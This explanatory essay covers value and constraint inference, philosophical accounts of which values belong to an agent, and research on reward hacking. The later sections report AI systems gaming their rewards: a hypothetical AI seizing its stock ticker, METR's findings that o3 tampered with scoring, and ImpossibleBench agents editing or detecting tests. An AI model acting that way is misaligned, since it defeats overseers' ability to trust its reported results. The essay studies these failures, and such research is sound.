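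They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. They argue that people must already share some of these, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Nobody seriously thinks the honest shepherd is a thief who always fails, but milder versions of the problem are common. For example, if people stop seeing their neighbours once a flood has passed, one observer may say that they never wanted the company, and another that they want it but are bad at arranging it without an emergency.

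### Inferring the constraint as well

A rival might also try to infer Ana's quota from her catches. To keep such problems manageable, researchers usually assume they know the reward and infer only the constraint. Scobee and Sastry did this in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), looking for the prohibitions that would make an expert's observed behaviour most likely. If the expert never takes a very rewarding route, a rule against that route makes the expert's choices less surprising.

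An observer could explain everything an expert does by assuming that whatever the expert didn't do was forbidden. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding prohibitions one at a time and preferring a small set. Several sets may still fit the expert's behavior. If an expert walks around the middle of a room, the middle is probably forbidden, but the far corners may be too, and the path would look the same either way.

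The method infers a constraint when an expert passes up a gain. Yue and colleagues derive formally that if an action would earn more than the expert's own and the expert never takes it, the action must break a constraint, because otherwise the expert could do better. That holds only for an expert who makes no mistakes. If a skipper lands 3 tonnes because she doesn't know where the other fish are, the method would infer that she has a quota.

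In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth proved that a learner doesn't need a separate constraint if the permitted cost functions form a convex cone, which here means that any non-negative multiple of a permitted cost is also permitted. The learner can then fold the multiplier λ into the cost and subtract the result from the reward. For example, a cost of x with λ = 4 becomes a cost of 4x. On a set of simulated control tasks, this simpler method did as well as earlier ones or better.

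The difference between inferring a prohibition and inferring a dislike matters when the learner moves to a new environment, as Liu and colleagues show with an example of two roads. The shorter road earns 10 and the detour earns 9, but the expert always takes the detour. The short road may pass through a place that is forbidden, or one that the expert dislikes by more than 1 point, say 1.5. Now suppose the detour earns only 8. A learner that inferred a prohibition still takes it, but one that inferred a dislike takes the short road, because it values that road at 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. Similarly, someone who would never betray a friend behaves the same as someone who would do it for a large enough sum, until somebody offers that sum.

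Yue and colleagues found the same trade-off in a more general setting. A learned penalty can stop working when the rewards or the workings of the environment change, but a learned cost keeps the agent safe wherever the dangerous regions of the old and new environments overlap. Their upper bound on the number of observations needed is about 1/(1 − γ)² times as high for learning a cost as for learning a penalty, or 100 times as high when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make a similar case for treating safety separately in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

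An inferred constraint mixes what matters to the agent with what the agent is able to do. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), methods that infer constraints from demonstrations tend to recover the states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure, rather than the failure states themselves. For example, a lorry driver near a cliff starts braking well before the edge. An observer would conclude that driving fast fifty metres from the edge is forbidden, although the driver only wants to avoid going over. With better brakes, the inferred forbidden zone would shrink. The paper suggests watching experts with different dynamics, such as different brakes, inferring a constraint from each, and keeping only what these constraints have in common. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim and colleagues instead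 vary the task and look for a constraint that holds across all the tasks.

### Which tests separate the explanations

The three skippers differ in how they respond to change. The table gives each one's best catch in tonnes per day.

| Change | Ana (quota) | Ben (concern for the stock) | Carla (levy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quota rises to 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Levy ends | 3 | 3 | 5 |
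| Fish sells for 2 more per tonne | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A rise in the price of fish distinguishes Ana from the others while the quota stays in place. When lifting a constraint would be dangerous, an observer can raise the stakes instead. The price rise doesn't distinguish Ben from Carla, because a concern and a levy have the same effect until somebody ends the levy.

The table assumes that Ben's concern stays at 4 whatever happens. Dan, by contrast, sincerely minds depleting the stock, but only while his quota and the talk in the harbour remind him of the shortage. A year after the quota rises to 5, he has stopped thinking about the shortage and lands 5 tonnes. Nobody could tell him from Ana, who never cared about the stock, by looking only at that year's catches.

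Suppose Ana and Dan each get a secret exemption from the old quota for one afternoon, when nobody will count the catch. Ana takes more fish and Dan doesn't. This short test mostly shows what they want now. A longer exemption shows what happens to Dan's concern without its support, and so how much his surroundings had been maintaining it. Both tests can mislead, since people may suspect that someone is watching, and a cautious person who intends to cheat may spend the first afternoon making plans.

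Even if we could learn everything about how Dan will behave from the two tests together, people could still disagree about whether the concern was ever his own. Philosophers have offered several criteria for deciding whether it was.

### Looking inside the agent

One criterion is whether the agent's internal machinery represents the value. Suppose each skipper plans the catch with an onboard computer. Ben's program subtracts 4 for every tonne taken from the stock, while Carla's looks up the current levy. The two programs recommend the same catch, but the concern for the stock is in Ben's machinery, whereas the levy is only in Carla's surroundings.

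Internal evidence can also separate agents whose choices never differ. Ben's function, 10x − x² − 4x, equals 6x − x², which might belong to someone who doesn't think about fish stocks and has less use for money. An observer might be able to tell the two apart by examining their programs, but not from the tonnage they choose. Such evidence adds to what an observer can learn from the policy, which was all that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer had.

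People have no line of code we can check to see what they value, and their wants overlap and conflict. It can also be unclear what an internal state represents. The cleaning robot that learned to go to doorways, where the dirt always was, presumably has an internal state that becomes active when it approaches one. It isn't obvious from looking at that state whether it represents dirt or doorways.

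### What a desire was selected for

Philosophers usually illustrate that problem with the example of a frog. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets that an experimenter moves past it. The same brain state triggers the snap each time, and it could represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing.

Ruth Millikan's answer is historical. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and later work, she defines a mechanism's function as whatever its ancestors did that explains why the mechanism survived and spread. Frogs' ancestors survived because snapping brought them food, so the state that triggers snapping represents food, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. If the state represented only small dark moving things, the frog would have been right. Applied to desires, this account allows an agent to have a value that its present behaviour no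 longer serves.

The best-known objection comes from a case that Donald Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical copy of Davidson, which walks off and goes about his life. This swampman has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so on a historical account its states have no functions and it wants nothing, even though it behaves as Davidson would. Millikan accepts this. She regards her account as a theory of what functions are in the actual world, much as chemistry is a theory of what water is, and does not expect it to match intuitions about imaginary cases.

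The swampman also raises a practical difficulty for someone deciding whether to lift a constraint. An exact copy of Dan would lose interest in the fish just as Dan does, and a copy of Ben would not. We can predict this from the present structure of the agent and its surroundings alone, so although history may explain why Dan is the way he is, knowing it would not improve the prediction.

### A fixed rule for changing circumstances

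Another way to place the value inside the agent is to say that it never changed. Perhaps Dan has always counted each tonne as a loss of 4 when fish seem scarce and as no loss when they seem plentiful. When the quota rises, the same rule gives a different answer because its input has changed. Sebastian Junger's claim that people turn to the group when they are in danger and to themselves when they are safe fits this pattern. On this account, the rule belongs wholly to the person, and people in modern life still have it.

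We can partly test this by telling Dan that the stock is collapsing. If he follows such a rule, he should cut his catch back to 3 at once, even with the higher quota. If his concern has decayed, he may barely change his catch.

However, following a fixed rule is too weak a test of whether a value belongs to the agent. Ana also follows a fixed rule, to land as much as the quota allows, up to 5 tonnes, and nobody would call the quota her value. Any dependence on circumstances becomes a fixed rule if we write the circumstances into it. The rule also doesn't determine which circumstances the agent would prefer to be in. Two people could both become generous in danger and selfish in safety, while one misses the generosity and the other is glad to be rid of it.

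### What the agent would endorse

That difference suggests a criterion based on reflection, under which an agent's own values are the ones it would stand by if it understood its situation and thought clearly. A man might find the ring, see what he would become with it, and throw it into the sea. He needs the constraint to stay honest, and he chooses to keep that constraint. By this criterion his honesty is his own, even though Glaucon is right that he would act unjustly if he kept the ring.

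The criterion works less well when the constraint also affects the reflection. Someone who has never had the chance to leave home may sincerely endorse staying there, and someone who has worn the ring for ten years may sincerely endorse taking what he likes. Both may be well informed and consistent. Relying on the person's judgment from before the change protects the man who threw the ring away, but it also binds people to preferences they formed under oppression. Specifying better conditions for reflection doesn't fully solve this, because the order in which people learn things can affect which values they end up endorsing. Choosing the right order seems to require already knowing the values the procedure was meant to identify.

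It is also unclear why reflective attitudes should outrank the others. If Dan wants to land 5 tonnes and also wishes he didn't want to, both desires are his. Reflection also gives no clear answer for agents that can't reflect. A dog, for example, may care about its owner without having any view on whether it should.

### Character that other people help to sustain

In *The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses* (2017), Mark Alfano and Joshua August Skorburg reject the assumption that a trait must lie inside the person who has it. They start from psychological evidence that people's conduct varies with their surroundings. They distinguish embedded character, which depends causally on social surroundings, from extended character, which partly consists of them. For example, if a man's friends expect him to be honest, he tries to be, and his conduct renews their expectations. On the extended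 view, his honesty may consist partly in this exchange.

This is the philosophical view closest to Tyre's interaction reading, which holds that part of a value lies in a constraint or in the agent's dealings with it. It also implies that a man who loses his friends and then his honesty has lost something real, which Glaucon's account rules out.

Critics of similar claims about the mind object that causing something is different from being part of it. A man couldn't be honest without oxygen, but oxygen isn't part of his honesty. Alfano and Skorburg's emphasis on two-way influence rules out oxygen but not a prison guard. A prisoner and a guard respond to each other all day, yet nobody thinks that staying in the cell expresses the prisoner's character. The friends seem to differ from the guard because the man wants them around and would look for others like them if they left. This brings back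 endorsement and its problems, although it depends only on an attitude he has now, not on what an idealised version of him would endorse.

### Tyre's two worries

Tyre hesitated over the interaction reading because it seemed to make evolution's aims our own. That follows only if the history of selection decides what an agent values, whereas the interaction reading is about what supports a value in the agent's present circumstances. Dan's harbour supports his concern for fish whether or not it helped his ancestors survive, and the scarcity that gave people a taste for sugar does not support that taste today.

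Even a historical account need not treat every desire as a desire for descendants. The frog's snapping spread because it led to food and so to more frogs, but Millikan takes the state behind it to represent food. On her approach, a craving for ice cream might be a mistake about nourishment, but it would not be a disguised wish for children. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss treating human biases as good solutions for an ancestral environment, which might make people's planners easier to infer. They object that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they say is "certainly not the case".

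Tyre worried that the obstacle reading seems to endorse wireheading, but it does so only with the further premise that people value only the sensation, which Tyre's imagined speaker states at the outset. Someone can hold the obstacle reading and reject that premise, because the reading leaves open what the agent wants. If Ben wants fish left in the sea, a device that made him feel as if the stock had recovered would give him nothing he wanted.

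### The company-running AI and contraception

Stuart Armstrong and Alex Turner disagreed about a case of this kind in an online exchange. Turner had asked whether a person choosing among value-altering pills, and understanding what each one did, would pick one that replaced almost all of their values. The question suggests that agents protect what they care about. Armstrong thought this was the wrong approach and offered another example.

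An AI runs a company, and its reward is the stock price shown on a ticker. While the AI is weak, it can raise the displayed price only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it seizes the ticker. Armstrong argued that the AI's reward function hasn't changed, and that seizing the ticker is a correct extrapolation of it. The AI has only gained the ability to raise the displayed price without making the company more valuable.

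Armstrong compared this to contraception. People once seemed to value having children and enjoying sex as a bundle, and contraception let them keep the enjoyment without the children. By present standards, this mostly seems faithful to what people wanted. But some people still disagree, and he expected that a survey taken before contraception would have produced mixed answers, especially if childbirth had become safe long before contraception arrived. He concluded that people pick out their "true values" partly in retrospect, by giving that name to whatever survived the change.

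Turner denied that contraception involved wireheading, a term he reserves for an agent that seeks reinforcement itself. He thought the desire for sex and the desire for children probably grew out of different kinds of past reinforcement, so there was no single reward signal to capture. He also thought that people keep their values fairly well as their understanding of the world changes, and that researchers should study the learning process that makes this possible. Armstrong agreed that people preserve and adjust something, but doubted that a process shaped by evolution and ordinary human experience would carry over to a superintelligence. He was more interested in finding a general method for extending values to new situations, much as people went from an instinctive grasp of very small numbers to rules for adding any numbers. Turner doubted that this grasp was instinctive.

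Whether Armstrong is right about the AI depends largely on what "its values" refers to. If they are the reward function as written, he is right almost by definition, because the function scores the ticker. If they are the goal the AI learned, the answer depends on its training, which the description of the case doesn't specify.

As with Ana's quota, a couple's behaviour fitted many different weightings of sex and children while the two came together, and easy contraception gave couples options that could distinguish between those weightings. But Armstrong's argument needs the earlier evidence to be thinner than it was. Couples who couldn't conceive often went on enjoying sex and grieved over having no children, which suggests that the two values were separate long before the pill. Many people who use contraception also choose to have children later, so the wish for children survived too.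 Armstrong's retrospective naming is more plausible for how much each value mattered. Someone who had never been able to choose between them may have had no settled answer, and may have formed their later answer by choosing.

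## Reward hacking when limits are relaxed

The reward of Armstrong's company-running AI was flawed from the start, but the flaw did no harm until the AI could take control of the ticker. Reward hacking often follows this pattern. A proxy objective can stop working because the agent became more capable, because it gained access to something it couldn't reach before, or because the proxy was so poor that even slight optimization pressure would have made it fail. A designer needs to know which of these happened, because restricting the agent's access doesn't fix a bad proxy.

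### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. The person's utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes. It keeps raising this proxy, moving only through possible states, until the proxy converges to its highest possible value.

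Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If no value can fall below zero, the best split is 5 each, since 4 × 5² = 100, and utility is 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement is highest when each of those is √50, or about 7.07, and the other two are zero. Utility is then about 14.14.

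The proxy may look good for some time before that. Here is one course the robot could take if diversity and well-being start high.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare attention left | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Best split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the best split | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
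| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the fourth stage, giving up the last unit of well-being raises revenue only from 7 to 7.07. The designers lose most of a unit of utility, but the proxy score still goes up, so the robot makes the trade.

Anyone who watched only the first three stages would have good evidence that the proxy worked. A robot too weak to get any further would still look well designed. The robot later does harm because it optimises for longer. The proxy is equally incomplete from start to finish, and the robot gains no new access along the way.

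### How low the floor is

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem says that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor. Otherwise the robot could improve its score by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes, so the state would not be final. This may be tolerable if the floors are high. With floors of zero, the website ends up about 6 units below its best possible outcome.

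Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no such limit. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means that it is closed and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any one direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for any level u, any proxy of this kind and any omitted attribute, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or below.

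The website's squares can't illustrate this because a large negative number also has a large square and would use up attention. Another example has two attributes, a and b, with a utility of a + b and a limit of 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ ≤ 16. The best choice is 3 for each, which gives a utility of 6. If the proxy counts only a, the robot lowers b as far as it can to make room for a. With a floor of 0 on b, a rises to 3.91 and utility is 3.91. With a floor of −10, a ends just below 4 and utility is about −6. With a floor of −100, a is still just below 4, but utility is about −96. Each further drop in b raises the proxy score slightly, because a gets closer to 4 without ever reaching it.

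The robot has the same proxy and skill in all three cases, and only the floor differs. Any given floor keeps the loss finite, but a low enough floor permits a loss of any size. In practice, a floor might be a law, or users who leave when a site becomes too unpleasant. People may not think of these as part of the robot's design, but its good behaviour depends on them.

The condition fails when the rate of exchange between attributes never gets worse. If the limit were a + b ≤ 10, each unit taken from b would add a unit to a. Utility would stay at 10 however unequal a and b became, so the incomplete proxy would be harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect harm when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last, or requires giving up more of the others, as is true of a great many things people care about.

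One remedy is to stop the robot from affecting whatever the proxy omits. With diversity and well-being held at 6, the website's robot has to stop at the second stage, with a utility of 19.48. But designers would have to protect attributes they couldn't list. They could instead keep changing the proxy so that it always counts the attributes that add most to utility for the resources they use. In the website example, these are whichever attributes are lowest, so the designers should reward revenue and engagement at first and switch the robot off once all four attributes reach 5. This works only if the robot wastes nothing it takes from the omitted attributes, changes the world slowly relative to how often the designers check it, and lets them change its goal. Each of these requirements is a constraint that a more capable robot might escape.

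### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is safe to raise by any amount. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what that would require. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

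J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, where switching from π to π′ raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. The proxy may still give equal scores to policies that differ in true value, as long as it never reverses their order.

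Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth twice as much.

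The unhackable proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 versus 0.9) but has a lower true value (1 versus 1.9). The reward functions are the same as before, but the robot has more policies to choose from.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set contains every policy, including random ones, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward is constant, giving every policy the same score. The argument is short for policies that can remember the past. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. They share a best policy and a worst one, and the robot can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which to follow. As the weight on the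 best policy goes from 0 to 1, both scores rise steadily from their lowest values to their highest. For any other policy π, some weight α gives a mixture with the same proxy score as π, and some weight β gives one with the same true score. If α and β differed, a mixture with a weight halfway between them would beat π on one score and lose to it on the other, making the pair hackable. So α and β are always equal, and the two rewards rank every policy in the same order.

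Keeping only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't prevent reward hacking. Both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction, including some that raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward.

A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, and a useful unhackable proxy exists whenever the policies differ in what they do. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually towards a reward that reverses the order of some pair of policies. The first pair to reverse must tie just before it does. Stopping at that tie gives a reward that no longer distinguishes between those two policies but has not reversed the order of any pair. In the house example, lowering the kitchen's reward from 1 to 0 produces ties of this kind.

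So a proxy's safety depends on both the proxy and what the agent can do. The proxy that counted grams of dirt, for example, could not be hacked until the robot was able to open its dust bag.

### A proxy that works under ordinary conditions

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable even if the only problem is an elaborate policy that leaves the dishes dirty and solves climate change. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find such a policy. They also point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

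Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the definition rules out almost every proxy people use, because it requires the proxy to match the true reward except in scale. They also want a definition that excludes proxies that were never reasonable. If someone rewards an agent for the exact opposite of what they want, true reward falls as the agent improves, but nobody would call that hacking a reasonable proxy.

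Their own definition starts from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. The automated cars learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The cars had always been able to stop on the ramps, so the result can't be explained by a new ability. Speed and short commutes had gone together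 only because human drivers hardly ever block ramps.

If the correlation depends on ordinary behaviour, staying close to ordinary behaviour should preserve it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound to this effect:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy has drifted from the base policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, which no longer rules out harm.

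They tested limits on drift in several simulators and on a chatbot, which they trained against a small learned reward while treating a larger one as the true reward. In the table, a higher true reward is better. One of the two limits measures drift by comparing the actions that the policies choose in each state, and the other also includes which states they reach.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Limit on actions (KL) | Limit on states and actions (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
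|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | n/a |

Without a limit, every agent did worse than its base policy. The insulin results show why the measure of drift matters. The proxy penalised the cost of insulin, and a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks very similar to the base policy when compared action by action. But the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose ends far outside the healthy range. For the chatbot, which gives a single answer, only the formula for drift differs between the columns.

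These figures are for the best strength of each limit that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. A designer who couldn't see the true reward would have to estimate the right strength. The pandemic figures suggest that a limit can also hold an agent back. Training on the true reward raised the score from −12.26 to −2.65, and no agent under a limit came close to that.

Designers can also correct the proxy itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep a hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. Their method trains an agent on the current reward, collects people's preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and adjusts the reward where it conflicts with those preferences. It mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that people reject and leaves the rest unchanged. In benchmark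 tasks like those above, it needed far fewer comparisons to reach good performance than methods that learned a reward from scratch. People have to keep making comparisons as the agent changes, because each new policy can reveal another mistake in the reward.

### An opponent that stops learning

In the generative adversarial network of Tyre's example, the discriminator corrects the generator's score in much this way as training goes on. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design with the following objective:

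V(D, G) = 𝔼[x ∼ p_data] log D(x) + 𝔼[x ∼ p_G] log(1 − D(x))

D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that picture x is real. Real pictures come from the distribution p_data and generated ones from p_G. Training adjusts the discriminator to make V large and the generator to make V small.

Consider first a discriminator that always responds as well as possible. For each picture, it has to choose D(x) to maximise p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)). An expression of the form m log y + n log(1 − y) is largest at y = m/(m + n), so the best discriminator is

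D\*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)).

Putting this back into the objective gives

V = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data ‖ p_G),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by making p_G equal to p_data. It then produces each kind of picture exactly as often as it occurs among the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than answer ½ every time.

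When the discriminator is frozen, the first term of V is constant, so the distribution of real pictures no longer affects the generator's problem. The generator only has to minimize the average of log(1 − D(x)) over its own pictures, and that average is lowest when it produces only the picture with the highest D(x). A lemma in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) states that if several pictures tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is equally good.

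Suppose that 60 per cent of the real pictures show dogs and 40 per cent show cats, and that the generator currently produces half of each. The best discriminator gives dogs a score of 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, and cats 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator's best response is to produce only dogs. If the discriminator is then retrained, the score for dogs falls to 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38, and the score for cats rises to 1, so a generator that responds fully will produce only cats. This cycle can continue indefinitely.

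Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) observed such a chase in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, where they trained a network on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. With standard training, the generator moved around the circle from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. When they changed the generator's updates to account for how the discriminator would respond over its next ten learning steps, the generator soon covered all eight.

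Another of their experiments varied the strength of the generator's opponent, the discriminator. The training pictures contained every combination of three handwritten digits, 1,000 in all. Under standard training, the generator produced about 31 of these combinations on average when the discriminator was a quarter of its size, and 628 when it was half its size. Ten steps of lookahead raised these averages to 327 and 817. The weaker discriminator mainly reduced the variety of the pictures in this experiment, which someone looking at one picture at a time might not notice. Tyre had supposed instead that a generator much stronger than its opponent would stop making good pictures.

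Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator could cause this collapse. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) attributes it to which network responds to the other. If the discriminator responds to the generator, the best generator reproduces the data, but if the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, it maps every input to one point. Ordinary training alternates small updates to each network and often behaves like the second case. Total collapse is rare in practice, according to the tutorial, but partial collapse is common. Goodfellow also doubts that the two networks need to be evenly matched, and sees no harm in a discriminator that overpowers the generator.

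This derivation gives Tyre's interaction reading some support. The generator's formula is the same whether the discriminator is learning or frozen, but the preference for realistic variety appears only when the discriminator responds. No single state of the discriminator contains that preference either. At the ideal end of training, the discriminator scores every real kind of picture ½, so freezing it then would leave the generator with no incentive to keep drawing dogs and cats in the right proportions, or to draw cats at all. The mathematics also fits the obstacle reading, but under either reading a designer who wanted to keep the variety would have to keep the discriminator learning.

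### Optimising against a fixed judge

Companies that train chatbots often use something similar to a frozen discriminator. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to score highly with that model. If the reward model stays fixed, the chatbot may learn to give answers that score well but that people would dislike.

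Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Since human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. They optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

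They measured how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise at first and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Both α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

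In their experiments, larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed higher gold scores. The size of the language model being optimised mattered little compared with the quality of the proxy and how far the optimisation went. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The more able model didn't exploit the proxy more in that test, but the test compared only two sizes and the task was only to write single answers.

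Random measurement error can't fully explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Some answers then get high proxy scores partly by luck, so if we pick the highest-scoring answers, only half of the apparent gain is real on average. But the average true score still rises with the proxy score, however hard we select. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so their proxies must have had another kind of error, such as rewarding a feature that is correlated with good answers only up to a point.

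The problem also occurs in some methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve of the same form as the one for reinforcement learning fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

Designers usually respond by penalising divergence from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the model closer to the reference policy, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from it. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. The result fits the chatbot experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, because stopping early is much better than training without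 a limit, and their models trained with a limit beat the one trained without.

How much drift to allow depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit on what any policy can gain from M comparisons when its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

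Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the fraction of those answers that are relevant to a given question. The first term in the minimum limits how selective a policy can be while staying close to the reference. The second reflects how much can be learned from the data. If an answer appears in no comparison, the best estimate is that its quality is average, so all the expected gain has to come from the answers people compared, of which there are at most 2M.

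Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data can't support any gain from further drift, which may do harm if the policy keeps following the proxy. Because this threshold is logarithmic, it rises slowly with more data. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues checked the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. Curves of the predicted form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Like Gao and colleagues, they tested one model against another rather than against people, whose judgements may be wrong in ways that a gold model's are not.

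### Reward hacking in current agents

Language models now also work as agents that write and run code over many steps, and automatic tests often score their work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's model o3 hacked the score in about 0.7 per cent of runs on a broad set of software tasks and about 30 per cent of runs on a smaller set of AI research tasks. Some of the hacks interfered with the measurement itself, which makes them wireheading.

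The same model produced both figures, so a difference in ability can't account for the gap. METR thought the gap probably arose because the agent could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks but usually couldn't in the others. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents take shortcuts on programming tasks whose tests have been altered to contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions fails these tests, so any pass means it took a shortcut, such as editing the tests or writing code that recognises them. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the impossible tasks. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate on these tasks to near zero, but it also made agents worse at ordinary tasks,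 where reading the tests legitimately helps. Giving agents read-only access to the tests was a compromise.

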